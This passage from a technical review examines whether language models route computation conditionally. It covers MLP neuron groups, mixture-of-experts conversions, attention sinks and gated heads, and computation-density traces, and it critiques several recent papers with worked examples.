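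By this test, 33.8 per cent of groups were functional for word senses, 21.4 per cent for facts and 12.0 per cent for tasks. Random groups in the same model scored 25.2, 6.1 and 0.7 per cent. The random score for word senses is high because the test treats the distinctions as independent, but one neuron may be good at many of them, so a random group that happens to contain a few such neurons passes. The evidence for grouping is the gap between real and random groups, which is large for facts and tasks but modest for word senses. The ranking of groups by function settled after about 15 per cent of pretraining, while the ranking of individual neurons took about 75 per cent.

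To test whether the groups affect behaviour, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues added noise to the activations of the most predictive groups in the last four layers. Disturbing 10 per cent of the groups in those layers, or about 3 per cent of all groups in the model, reduced average accuracy by nearly 30 per cent, roughly to the level of guessing. Disturbing the same number of neurons, chosen because they were individually predictive, did less harm once the share disturbed exceeded 6 per cent. The researchers interpret this as a sign that neurons in a group cooperate.

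This is weaker evidence of routing than it appears. Noise activates neurons that are normally silent, so some of the damage may be the spoofing that Li and Janson describe. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues also ranked the groups by their combined usefulness across four tasks, and accuracy fell on five other tasks too. The disturbed groups were clearly important, but to demonstrate routing, researchers would have to show that disturbing the groups for one task harms that task and leaves the others mostly intact.

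### Groups in gated models

Both of these methods rely on ReLU. Zhang, Lin and colleagues replaced BERT's GELU activation with ReLU and retrained it briefly so they could include it, which means they tested a slightly different network from the original. More recent work looks for groups directly in gated models.

Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2025), in *Analytical FFN-to-MoE Restructuring via Activation Pattern Analysis*, count a neuron as active on a token if its activation is among the K largest in the layer by magnitude. In Llama-2-7B with K set to 1,000, most neurons were active on about 7 per cent of tokens, but a minority were active on nearly all of them. The 7 per cent figure is not very informative, because choosing 1,000 of a layer's 11,008 neurons for each token fixes the average at about 9 per cent. The minority matters more, because if a grouping method scatters those neurons across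 many groups, every group will seem necessary for every token.

Pei and colleagues therefore put the always-active neurons in a shared group that runs for every token, and cluster the others by the tokens on which they are active. They use the activation of the most typical neuron in each cluster as that cluster's routing score. With 25 per cent sparsity and brief fine-tuning, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 68.9 to 63.4 per cent. An earlier method that clusters neurons by weights alone reached 58.4 per cent under the same conditions.

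Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertWeaver*, use no training. They record each neuron's average gate activation on a range of tasks, then divide the standard deviation of these averages by their mean. Neurons with a low ratio behave much the same on every task. They dominate the first and last layers, while the middle layers have many task-specific neurons. Zhao and colleagues form a shared group, cluster the remaining neurons, and average the gate weights in each cluster to make a router. In the toy block, averaging the input weights gives scores of x₁ − 1.5x₂ and x₂ − 1.5x₁. On input A these are 1.5 and −3.5, so the router correctly picks neurons 1 and 2.

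Zhao and colleagues also report how much accuracy is lost by choosing whole groups:

| Model | Intact | Single neurons, 50% left out | Groups, 25% left out | Best permanent pruning, 25% left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 72.8 | 68.2 | 60.4 | 48.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2 | 72.9 | 67.0 | 65.0 |

Leaving out groups did about three times as much damage as leaving out single neurons, even though only half as many neurons were left out. The comparison is slightly unfair to the groups, because single neurons were chosen using gates the model had already computed, while groups were chosen using an estimate. An oracle choice of groups, like the one in *MoEfication*, would separate the damage caused by routing errors from the damage caused by neurons not fitting into groups. Even so, the useful neurons in these models seem to be largely scattered across groups. The advantage of an input-dependent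 choice over permanent pruning also varies, from twelve points in Llama to two in Qwen.

Successfully converting a dense model into experts doesn't establish that the experts were already there, particularly if the conversion involves much further training. Papers on these conversions nevertheless tend to describe the experts as discoveries. *ToMoE*, for example, calls them "inherently present within dense models". Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *LLaMA-MoE*, divided Llama-2-7B into experts in four ways and trained the results on billions more tokens. Random groups did best, and groups clustered by weights did much worse. They suggest that a non-random division introduces a bias that makes recovery harder when the router and the experts are learning together. The final model started from random groups, yet experts in its deeper layers came to specialize in particular kinds of text. Specialized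 experts in a converted model may therefore result from the conversion.

Firing patterns in an unmodified model avoid this problem. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026) describes seven neurons in layer 11 of GPT-2 that fire on most tokens, and an eighth that mostly fires when they don't. If they were independent, the eighth neuron and one of the seven would fire together on about 44,200 of 500,000 tokens, but they did on only 18,259. The eighth neuron's firing rate varied by 94.3 percentage points depending on how many of the seven were active. The largest such range among 1,000 random sets of neurons was 53.5 points, and the pattern disappeared with random weights. The eight neurons were found by searching for unusual firing rates, so the contrast with random sets is probably somewhat exaggerated. The eight are also a tiny fraction of the layer's thousands of neurons.

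### Training a mixture of experts to imitate a layer

A layer's computation may be conditional even though its neurons don't divide neatly into groups. Boix-Adsera (2025), in *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM*, proposes that a mixture of experts with few active neurons can approximate the dense MLP layers of a pretrained transformer with a small average squared error on the inputs those layers receive when the model processes text. Two theorems explain why the type of input matters so much.

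The first concerns inputs that have no structure at all. Let x be a vector of d independent Gaussian numbers, each with variance 1/d, and let the target be the identity function, f(x) = x. A mixture has m experts with w neurons each, and for each input it runs k of them with equal weight. The theorem states that there are constants c and c′ such that, if

- k · w < d/2 (fewer than d/2 active neurons), and
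- mᵏ ≤ exp(c · d) (not too many possible combinations of experts),

then the average squared error is greater than c′, however large d is. Always outputting zero gives an error of 1, so c′ is a fixed fraction of the worst sensible result.

The proof uses the router's division of the input space into regions, one for each combination of experts. Within a region, the mixture is a small MLP with k · w neurons. Each neuron reads the input along one direction, so more than half of the input's dimensions have no effect on the MLP's output. The MLP could still reproduce x if the inputs in the region hardly varied along those dimensions. But Gaussian inputs vary equally in every direction, so a region that is thin in so many directions has an extremely small probability. Because the number of combinations is limited, all such regions together cover only a small part of the space.

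The second theorem assumes that inputs are sparse in a dictionary, meaning that every input is a weighted sum of at most k vectors from a fixed list of m. Work on sparse autoencoders, which are trained to rewrite a model's activations in this form, suggests that this assumption is approximately true of language models. The theorem also requires the dictionary vectors to be nearly perpendicular to each other, where γ measures how far they are from perpendicular. Under these assumptions, a mixture of m single-neuron experts, k of them active, can approximate any linear function f(x) = Ax on inputs of length at most 1, with an error of at most γ times the norm of A (the most by which A can stretch a vector).

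This proof constructs the mixture directly. It has one expert for each dictionary vector vᵢ, scaled to length 1, and that expert computes

k · A vᵢ (vᵢ · x).

The dot product measures how much of vᵢ the input contains, and A vᵢ is the output that this component should produce. The router runs the k experts whose vectors make up the input and weights each by 1/k, which cancels the factor k. Because the vectors are nearly perpendicular, their components add up to almost exactly x, and the experts' outputs add up to almost exactly Ax. In the simplest case, where each input is one of d perpendicular unit vectors, one active neuron is enough, while an ordinary MLP needs d. Boix-Adsera uses wider experts to extend the result to polynomials in which the dictionary vectors interact in sufficiently simple ways.

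The theorem assumes a router that can identify the right vectors. Sparse autoencoders can do this fairly well using the same kind of calculation as an ordinary router.

Boix-Adsera then tested the hypothesis on the middle MLP layers of three small models: layer 3 of Pythia-70M, layer 9 of Gemma-3-270M and layer 12 of Pythia-410M. Running Wikipedia text through the earlier layers produced about 4 million training inputs and 200,000 test inputs for each. Boix-Adsera then trained new networks, called students, to reproduce each layer's output. Some students were ordinary MLPs, and others were mixtures of 10,000 or 100,000 single-neuron experts, plus a shared expert that always ran and had as many neurons as there were active experts.

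With the same number of active neurons, the mixtures explained more of the variance in the layer's output than the MLPs did. In some cases with Gemma-3-270M and Pythia-410M, a mixture matched an MLP with eight times as many active neurons. For Pythia-70M, a mixture with 128 shared neurons and 128 active experts left 2.3 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 3.0 per cent for a mixture with 256 active experts and no shared neurons.

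The control repeated the training on Gaussian inputs with the same mean and covariance as the real ones, and the mixtures' advantage almost vanished. The advantage must therefore come from structure in the real inputs beyond their covariance, not from mixtures being better students in general or from the inputs varying in only a few directions, since the Gaussian inputs vary in the same ones. Sparsity in a dictionary is a good candidate, but other structure might have the same effect, such as clustering by the current token.

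Comparing students by active neurons leaves out the router's computation. Pythia-70M's stream has 512 numbers and its MLP blocks have 2,048 neurons, so the original layer takes about 2.1 million multiplications per token. Even with the compressed router that Boix-Adsera used, scoring 10,000 experts takes about 1.3 million, and scoring 100,000 takes about 12.9 million, six times as many as the original layer. The experiment is therefore evidence about the structure of the function the layer computes, but it doesn't measure possible savings.

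The result also does not show that the trained layer contains a router. The students have many more neurons than the original layer and learn their weights from scratch, so their experts need not correspond to any group of neurons in the model. The second theorem holds for every matrix A, even a random one, so the sparsity it relies on is entirely in the inputs. A useful further control would be to train the same students to imitate an MLP layer with random weights on the real inputs. If the mixtures had the same advantage there, the structure would come from the earlier layers rather than the layer being imitated.

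The evidence is also limited to one layer in each of three models with at most 410 million parameters. Middle layers may be favourable cases, since Zhao and colleagues found the most task-specific neurons there. Boix-Adsera measured the error in a single layer's output, so it is unclear how much a model's predictions would change if mixtures replaced all of its MLP layers and their errors accumulated.

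## Finding attention heads that switch themselves off

A head's attention weights must sum to one, so its output is always a weighted average of value vectors. That average is close to zero only if the values cancel out or most of the weight falls on positions whose values are close to zero. An attention sink is often such a position.

Suppose a head sees a sink and ten content tokens. The content tokens all score 0, their values average (3, 4), and the sink's value is (0, 0). If the sink scores 6.19, it receives e^6.19 / (e^6.19 + 10) = 0.98 of the attention, which leaves 0.02 for the other ten tokens together. The head's output is then

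- with the sink: 0.98 · (0, 0) + 0.02 · (3, 4) = (0.06, 0.08), which has length 0.1
- with attention spread over the content only: (3, 4), which has length 5

The sink makes the output fifty times smaller. But if the sink's value were (5, 0), the same attention weights would give (4.96, 0.08), which is about as long as the output without a sink. So heavy attention to one token is not enough to show that a head is idle.

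### A head that is active on code and dormant on prose

*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) calls a head *dormant* on a token if it adds very little to the residual stream, and *active* if it adds a lot. The main example in a language model is head 25 in layer 16 of Llama 2-7B, counting from zero. This head puts most of its attention on a sink when the text is from Wikipedia, but spreads it over other tokens when the text is code from GitHub. Setting the head's output to zero raised the model's loss considerably on GitHub samples but hardly at all on Wikipedia ones.

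This is good evidence that the head's activity depends on the input, because it combines a comparison across inputs with an ablation. But Guo and colleagues chose this head because its behaviour is easy to interpret. One head can't show how common the pattern is, although they report that many others also depend on context. Code and prose also differ in too many ways for the test to identify what activates the head.

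Guo and colleagues showed this switching token by token in a toy one-layer transformer trained on sequences of characters. After most characters, the next one was drawn at random, with probabilities that depended only on the current character. After any of three trigger characters (t, e and the space), the next character repeated the one before the trigger. The trained head attended to the first token everywhere except at triggers, where it attended to the character it had to copy. Removing the head made copying worse than a random guess but did not affect the other predictions. Removing the MLP block made those other predictions nearly random, while copying stayed well above chance.

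### Counting inactive heads

In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how many heads a model can do without on a given input. They compared twelve rules for scoring heads. Six score a head by its average attention to the first token, the entropy of its attention weights, the length of the first token's value vector, the average length of all its value vectors, the length of its output at the last token, or the average length of its output over all tokens. The other six divide each of these scores by its average over the heads in the same layer.

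They tested the rules on 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, using MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. For each question, they scored every head, zeroed the output of heads whose scores were past a threshold, and checked the model's answer. They varied the threshold to find the largest share of heads that each rule could remove while keeping accuracy within 1 per cent of the intact model's. The table gives this share for some of the models.

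| Model | Heads removed by first-token attention (%) | Heads removed by the best other rule (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.56 | 17.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1.01 | 10.97 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.42 | 8.34 |
| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | 1.46 | 19.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.25 | 7.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 11.04 | 9.88 |
| Average of all 14 models | 4.61 | 12.18 |

The average of 12.18 per cent is slightly overstated, because it uses whichever of eleven rules worked best for each model on the same benchmark. But the rule based on average output length relative to the rest of the layer was the best of the twelve for 8 of the 14 models and in the top three for 13. The corresponding averages were higher on two other benchmarks, at 21.38 per cent for PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and 14.45 per cent for WinoGrande.

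Output length works better than attention to the first token because a head can be inactive in several ways, and first-token attention detects only one of them. Qwen 2.5 7B tends to use the second token as its sink, and OLMo 2 models use two sinks. A head can also spread its attention over several tokens that all have tiny values. In each case the output is small, but the first token's share of attention may not be large. To label 15 per cent of heads as inactive in OLMo 2 7B Instruct on MMLU, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had to set the threshold for first-token attention as low as 0.077. A head just above that threshold gives over 90 per cent of its attention to other tokens, so removing such heads does damage, as one would expect.

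Where a head's output is measured matters less. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured it before the matrix multiplication that writes it to the residual stream. Measuring it afterwards gave nearly the same result on three models, with 8.29 per cent of heads removable on average instead of 8.60.

Some of the inactive heads may be inactive on every input. These tests compared the rules with removing random heads, which shows that the rules choose well, but not that the choice has to change between questions. Comparing them with removing the *same* heads for every question would show how much of the 12 per cent depends on the input. The scores are also averages over a whole question. A head with an output of length 5 on 2 per cent of tokens and 0 on the rest has an average of 0.1, so the rule could label it inactive even though it is essential on a few tokens.

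Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that fine-tuning barely changed the distribution of scores. Yet the share of removable heads rose from 8.34 to 18.95 per cent after the first stage of fine-tuning in OLMo 2, and fell from 17.11 to 10.97 per cent between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The number of heads a model can lose evidently depends on more than the size of their outputs.

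None of this saves computation by itself, since the best rule requires a head's output before it can decide whether to discard it.

### Sinks that do nothing and sinks that broadcast

A head that attends mostly to one token may be doing something useful with it. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a *no-op* sink, which lets a head add almost nothing, from a *broadcast* sink, which lets it add nearly the same non-zero vector to many tokens. The two kinds of sink can produce identical attention maps.

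Their first diagnostic is the length of the sink's value vector. If a head gives the sink at least 1 − ε of its attention and its output is no longer than δ, then

length of the sink's value ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε),

where V is the length of the longest value. This holds because the other tokens together can cancel out at most εV of the sink's contribution. In the example at the start of the section, ε is 0.02, δ is 0.1 and V is at least 5. If V is exactly 5, the sink's value can't be longer than about 0.2. Cancellation is a realistic alternative to a null value only when attention is spread out.

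The second diagnostic is the rank of the update, the number of independent directions in the vectors that the head adds across all tokens. If every token attends almost entirely to the same sink, the head adds multiples of a single vector and the rank is close to 1. Fesser and colleagues use *stable rank*, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, which very weak directions barely affect. A sink is probably broadcasting if it has an ordinary value and the head's update has a rank close to 1.

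The third is intervention. Changing the sink's value vector while keeping the attention weights fixed tests what the sink contributes, and blocking attention to the sink tests whether the head depends on it as a destination.

| Intervention | No-op sink | Broadcast sink |
|---|---|---|
| Set the sink's value to zero | Little change | Large change |
| Use the sink's value from another input | Little change | Fairly small change in pretrained models |
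| Use the value of an ordinary token | Large change | Large change |
| Block attention to the sink | Large change | Large change |

Fesser and colleagues first tried these tests on a small attention head that had to add nothing for some tokens and make an update for others. The head gave the sink 99.29 per cent of its attention in the first case and 1.22 per cent in the second. The sink's contribution was about 125 times shorter than an ordinary token's. Setting the sink's value to zero left the error at 0.019, but replacing it with an ordinary value raised the error to 0.500. The attention weights could therefore have carried a large update, and the head was idle only because the sink's value was almost zero.

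The pretrained models in the study are vision transformers, which process image patches instead of words. In DINOv2-G, the sinks fell into two clusters. Those in early and middle layers had values less than a fifth of the usual length, while those in deeper layers had values of ordinary length and updates of rank close to 1. The intervention results were consistent with this division. But replacing a broadcast sink's value with its value from a different image had a fairly small effect, which suggests that these sinks mostly add a constant vector and carry little information about the image.

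These proportions may not carry over to language models. In a vision transformer every patch can attend to every other, whereas in a language model the first token can attend only to itself, so it can't collect information from later tokens. There is direct evidence that many sinks in language models are null. In *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that the first token's value is close to zero in several language models, and setting it to exactly zero hardly affected performance.

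### Replacing sinks with explicit gates

If no-op sinks exist to turn heads down, a head with another way to reduce its output should not need them. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by multiplying each head's output by a gate, σ(xW), where x is the current token's vector, W is a trained matrix and σ is the sigmoid function. A gate near 0 turns the head off regardless of its attention weights. In the ungated model, the first token received 46.7 per cent of attention on average, and 83 per cent in layer 21. With gates, these figures fell to 4.8 and 4 per cent.

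Gating also improved the models. In a mixture of experts with 15 billion parameters, one gate per head added only 1.6 million parameters and lowered perplexity from 6.026 to 5.792. Using 50% more heads instead added 201 million parameters and lowered perplexity only to 5.953. Gating helped less in a dense model of 1.7 billion parameters trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, where it lowered perplexity from 6.180 to 6.130 with the total number of parameters held constant.

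These results don't show whether the gate has to depend on the input, since a fixed gate could also turn down heads that are rarely useful. To test this, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter dense model with different gates. They measured the sink ratio, which is based on how many heads give the first token more than a set share of their attention.

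| Gate depends on | Form of the gate | Sink ratio (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | – | 46.0 | 10.1 |
| Current token's vector | One per channel | 4.5 | 10.0 |
| Current token's vector | One per head | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Current token's vector | One for all heads | 31.2 | 10.2 |
| Nothing (fixed after training) | One per channel | 42.2 | 10.1 |
| Nothing (fixed after training) | One per head | 41.3 | 10.1 |
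| Position only | – | 41.1 | 10.1 |
| Token identity only | – | 31.1 | 10.0 |

Fixed gates left most sinks in place, while gates that could respond to context and act on individual heads removed nearly all of them. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks are a learned form of input-dependent gating. In the last row, a gate that depends only on the token, not its context, reduced the sink ratio by about a third, so some of the switching may be predictable from the token alone.

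Gates don't remove every kind of sink. When Fesser and colleagues added gates to a vision transformer, no-op sinks fell from 0.25 per image to 0.00, but broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. This supports the idea that gates specifically replace no-op sinks, but adding gates can also reorganize a model's attention in other ways.

The one contrary result comes from very small models. Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, trained models of about one million parameters and did not reproduce the effect of gating. They removed almost all of the sink by changing the training objective but not the architecture. Qiu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both found a large effect of gating in models over a thousand times bigger, so the failure to reproduce it is better evidence of a limit on small experiments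 than of a problem with gating.

Sun and colleagues also found that the sink ratio depends on which positions count towards the training loss. When they computed the loss only from position 1,024 onwards, the ratio fell from 46.0 to 13.0 per cent, and when they started at position 2,048, it fell to 1.2 per cent. They infer that sinks mainly help heads make short-range predictions by reducing the influence of distant tokens. The sinks may instead have moved to other tokens. With no loss on the first thousand tokens, the model could use any of them as a sink, and a measure based on the first token would not detect this.

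### A task that requires a sink

Softmax makes sinks inevitable for some tasks, though not in every model. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves this for a task modelled on heads like the one in Llama 2-7B. Each sequence starts with a special token that has no content. One later token is marked as the trigger, and the remaining tokens have random content. The model must output the average of all the tokens so far except the first when it reaches the trigger, and zero at every other position.

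The single-layer theorem shows that a softmax attention model that solves the task almost perfectly must have an almost perfect sink at the first token. Formally, for any ε, δ > 0, there is an error level η such that every model with a worst-case error of at most η puts at least 1 − ε of its attention on the first token at every later position except the trigger, with probability at least 1 − δ.

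The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that at some non-trigger position the model gives a content token a substantial share of its attention. The output there must still be close to zero.
2. The values of several tokens could cancel in one sequence, but the model must also output zero on shorter sequences that contain fewer of them. Removing tokens can only increase the softmax weight of those that remain. The value of the attended token must therefore be close to zero by itself.
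3. This applies to a whole range of possible tokens, so the range includes two tokens with clearly different content whose values are both close to zero.
4. Put each of them just before a trigger, in sequences that are otherwise the same. The correct averages differ, but the model's outputs can't differ enough to match them, because neither token contributes anything noticeable. The model therefore makes a large error on at least one of the sequences.

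The only way out is to put the weight on the first token, whose value can be zero because the task never needs it.

*ReLU attention* doesn't have this problem. It replaces the softmax with max(0, score), divided by the number of earlier positions, so the weights don't have to sum to one. Ran-Milo constructs a one-layer model of this kind that solves the task exactly and gives the first token no attention at any non-trigger position. All its scores at those positions are zero or negative, so the head adds nothing. In experiments with sequences of 16 tokens, trained softmax models developed strong sinks and ReLU models did not. Guo and colleagues found the same contrast on their copying task.

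With several layers, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some non-trigger position. It doesn't determine which layer or how many positions. In a trained model with four layers of four heads, Ran-Milo found a head with almost no attention on the first token, while others had clear sinks. The theorem also covers only attention layers without MLP blocks or gates. It proves that a softmax head needs a sink to do nothing by default and perform a precise operation when a trigger appears. Some heads in language models plausibly behave this way, but the theorem doesn't establish that every sink in those models has that function.

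### Are attention heads a mixture of experts?

Fu and colleagues go further and argue that sinks turn an attention layer into a natural mixture of experts. Their argument starts by rewriting a head's output. If the sink's value is zero and its weight is w, then

output = (1 − w) · (average of the other values, weighted by their share of the remaining attention).

The factor 1 − w multiplies the rest of the output just as an explicit gate would. In the example at the start of the section it is 0.02. Fu and colleagues show that it is also a sigmoid:

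1 − w = σ(L − s),

where s is the sink's score and L is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the other scores. With ten content tokens scoring 0, L is ln 10 ≈ 2.30, and σ(2.30 − 6.19) is 0.02 as before. In this comparison the heads are the experts and the sink is the router.

The algebra is correct for a null sink, and it explains why explicit gates can replace sinks so readily. The comparison describes routing less well. A router usually chooses a fixed number of experts, so choosing one excludes another, whereas each head's gate is independent and all the heads in a layer can be open or nearly closed at once. A router also decides before the experts run, but a head's gate depends on its scores for every earlier token, so most of the work of choosing where to attend is done before the gate is known. Even if a program then skipped the weighted average, it would still have to store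 the current token's key and value for later tokens.

The formula also fails for broadcast sinks, where the sink's value is not zero. A gate close to 1 does not guarantee a large output either, since the other values may be small or cancel each other out.

Fu and colleagues' own measurements raise the most serious difficulty. They averaged each head's gate over many tokens and found that a few heads in each layer had high averages while many had low ones. They call this *head collapse*, by analogy with mixtures of experts in which the router keeps choosing the same few experts. If the same heads are open on every token, the use of heads is uneven but not conditional on the token.

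A head's average gate doesn't show whether the head is routing. A head with an average gate of 0.1 might have a gate of 0.1 on every token, or it might be fully open on a tenth of tokens and closed on the rest, like the copying head in Guo and colleagues' toy model. Only the second head is routing. As with neurons, the variation across tokens distinguishes the two, so a study of implicit routing in attention should report that variation for each head's gate.

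## Estimating how much of the network one prediction needs

Kervadec and colleagues estimate how much computation a token's prediction needs by searching the whole network at once for a small part that gives nearly the same prediction. Adding up the neurons and heads the token uses would not measure this. A head may have a large output that affects only later blocks whose own outputs don't affect the prediction, and a part that looks dispensable may become essential once other parts are missing.

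### From a graph to a density

The method treats one run of a model on one text as a graph. Each node is the state of one token's residual stream at one depth, and it is exactly the sum of its incoming edges, which are vectors. A residual edge carries the token's previous state forward, an MLP edge carries the output of an MLP block, and an attention edge carries what one head moves from one token to another. Deleting an edge removes one term from the sum.

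An edge's importance is the sum of the absolute values of its vector's entries, so the vector (3, −1) scores 4. The search starts from the last token's final state and works backwards. It keeps every incoming edge that scores at least a set threshold, moves to the nodes where those edges begin, and repeats. These edges form a *trace*, and a lower threshold gives a larger one. Kervadec and colleagues then run the model with all other edges set to zero and compare the trace's prediction with the full model's using total variation distance, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). They prefer it to the more common KL divergence, which has no upper limit and can depend heavily on very unlikely tokens.

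*Computation density* is the area under the curve of this error against trace size:

density = ∫₀¹ error(s) ds,

where s is the share of the graph's edges in the trace. In practice they measure the error at a few sizes and join the points with straight lines. If the error is 1, 0.4 and 0 at sizes 0, 0.3 and 1, then

density = 0.3 · (1 + 0.4)/2 + 0.7 · (0.4 + 0)/2 = 0.21 + 0.14 = 0.35.

Two predictions can both have a density of 0.35 and need different shares of the network. If the error stays at 1 until the trace has 35 per cent of the edges and then drops to 0, those edges reproduce the prediction exactly. If the error is 0.35 at every size short of the full graph, only the full graph reproduces the prediction exactly.

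### Dense on average, but not equally for every text

Kervadec and colleagues applied the method to 13 models from the Qwen, OLMo and Mistral families, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. They used 15 thresholds and 5,000 fragments of Wikipedia text averaging 20 words. In every model the error fell roughly in a straight line as the trace grew, without a sudden drop at which a small trace became sufficient. A straight line from 1 to 0 has a density of 0.5, and most densities were near the middle of the range. In OLMo 2 7B, traces with 30 per cent of the edges recovered little more than the most likely token. The researchers concluded that language models generally compute densely.

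Density varied considerably between texts. One fragment with a density of 0.8 describes the history of mathematics in social analysis and breaks off after the word "Then", where almost anything could follow. Different models tended to agree on which texts were dense, so density must depend partly on the text. The rank correlation between pairs of models averaged 0.48, where 1 means that two models put the texts in the same order and 0 means that their orders are unrelated.

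The evidence that density varies because uncertain predictions need more computation is weak. The correlation between density and the entropy of the output, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens, was between 0.06 and 0.28. Even at 0.28, a linear relationship with entropy accounts for only 8 per cent of the variation in density.

Five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters each continued 660 prompts from fiction, news and Wikipedia by 30 tokens. A regression then predicted each word's density from its frequency and its position, which determines how much context precedes it. Rare words had higher densities in all five models. Later words had lower densities in three models, while position made little difference in the other two.

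The effect of position may come partly from measuring size as a share of the graph's edges. Each head has an edge for every pair of tokens, so the number of attention edges grows roughly with the square of the text's length. If a prediction depended on 10,000 edges both after 50 tokens of context and after 100, its share of the graph would be about a quarter as large in the longer text. Density could therefore fall even if the prediction needed the same amount of computation.

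### The sparse-or-dense dispute

The finding that computation is dense seems to contradict research on skipping parts of a network. *Deja Vu* estimated that a model can do without over 80 per cent of its attention heads and 95 per cent of its MLP neurons on a given input. *Polar Sparsity* (2025) reports that, on average, under 1 per cent of neurons in early layers are active per token.

Part of the contradiction comes from the choice of unit. Kervadec and colleagues' graph treats a whole MLP block as a single edge, so a block with 95 per cent of its neurons inactive counts the same as one with every neuron active. Another part comes from the model family, since the *Deja Vu* estimate is based mainly on OPT, a family of ReLU models, while the Qwen, OLMo and Mistral models are gated.

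Later the same year, in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) described "pervasive sparsity" in models much like those they had earlier called dense. They had changed the search to divide each edge's score by the total for all edges into the same node, and to add edges one at a time, always taking the best available, until the trace reaches a set size.

Suppose node A has incoming edges that score 10, 5 and 5, and node B has incoming edges that score 1, 0.1 and 0.1. A threshold of 2 keeps all of A's edges and none of B's, which leaves B at zero. Dividing each score by the total for its node changes A's scores to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 and B's to 0.83, 0.08 and 0.08, so the search first picks the edge that supplies most of B's input.

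| | *Sparse or Dense?* | *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 13, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters | 10, with 7 to 14 billion parameters |
| Average length of text | 20 words | 40 words |
| Edges that recover the top token | About 30% (OLMo 2 7B) | About 0.1% |
| Average rank correlation between models | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Correlation with output entropy | 0.06 to 0.28 | 0.04 to 0.37 |

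A trace that recovers the top token shows how much computation is enough, but a search can miss smaller traces that would also work. Both methods therefore give only an upper limit on the computation needed, and the lower of the two limits is the better estimate. The earlier figure of 30 per cent was high mostly because the search was poor. The comparisons between texts held up much better. The same texts were still dense across models, entropy still had a weak effect, and more frequent words still had lower densities, with correlations from −0.45 to −0.22.

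But 0.1 per cent of the edges may represent a tenth or more of the arithmetic, because MLP blocks do most of the arithmetic on short texts and have very few of the edges. In Kervadec and colleagues' example, a model with 32 layers of 32 heads that reads 100 tokens has 5,022,103 edges, of which only 3,101 are MLP edges. A trace with 0.1 per cent of the edges has about 5,000. In Qwen3-14B, about a fifth of the edges in traces of that relative size were MLP edges. At that rate, the trace would include about 1,000 MLP edges, or a third of all the MLP edges in the model. For a text of 50 tokens, which is closer to the length of those in the experiment, the same calculation gives a sixth.

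The estimate also depends on how much of the prediction the trace has to preserve. About 1 per cent of the edges recovered the most likely tokens that together make up 40 to 60 per cent of the probability. Recovering much more than 60 per cent took about ten times as many edges. A model that counts as sparse when it always outputs the most likely token can therefore count as dense when it samples from the whole distribution.

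The network looks even sparser under a narrower criterion, such as preserving only the model's preference between two words. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs, such as "is" and "are" after "The parents". They replaced the activations of all but a chosen set of MLP neurons with averages over many sentences. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve almost all of the difference between the two verbs' logits, in a model with about 459,000 neurons per token.

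Arora and colleagues measured what distinguishes one verb form from the other, a much smaller part of the computation than Kervadec and colleagues set out to measure. The 200 neurons may not be enough to predict the next word, because the averages still contain whatever the test sentences have in common, including the fact that a verb comes next. The logit difference also depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. If "are" fell from 0.4 to 0.004 and "is" from 0.02 to 0.0002, the difference would not change, but the total variation distance would be at least 0.41.

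The task does not determine density either. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) compares ordinary models with models whose training forced most weights to zero. At a similar loss, the sub-networks sufficient for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller in the sparse models. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that concentrates a model's attention on far fewer connections without raising its loss. A dense trace therefore shows how one set of weights makes a prediction, and another set might make the same prediction using much less of the network.

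### How much of the trace changes with the text

Small traces are evidence of uneven computation, but not necessarily of routing. At 0.1 per cent of the edges, Kervadec and colleagues found that about 80 per cent of a trace came from early and early-middle layers. In Qwen3-14B, the 20 per cent of components that appeared most often supplied 80 per cent of all the edges across texts. The traces for two random texts shared about half of the components that appeared in either. If the traces are the same size, about two-thirds of each one's components also appear in the other, so small traces for different texts contain mostly the same components. Larger traces spread over more components. The overlap was measured between whole heads and blocks, so it would not detect texts that use different neurons within the same block.

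### What the search can miss

Magnitude is an imperfect guide to importance. If three edges carry (5, 0), (−5, 0) and (0, 1) into a node, the first two cancel and the node's state is (0, 1). The search gives the third edge the lowest score, even though it alone determines the result. In practice, magnitude did better than similarity in direction, and traces did better than random selections of the same size. The scores are therefore informative, but these comparisons don't show how much smaller the best possible trace is.

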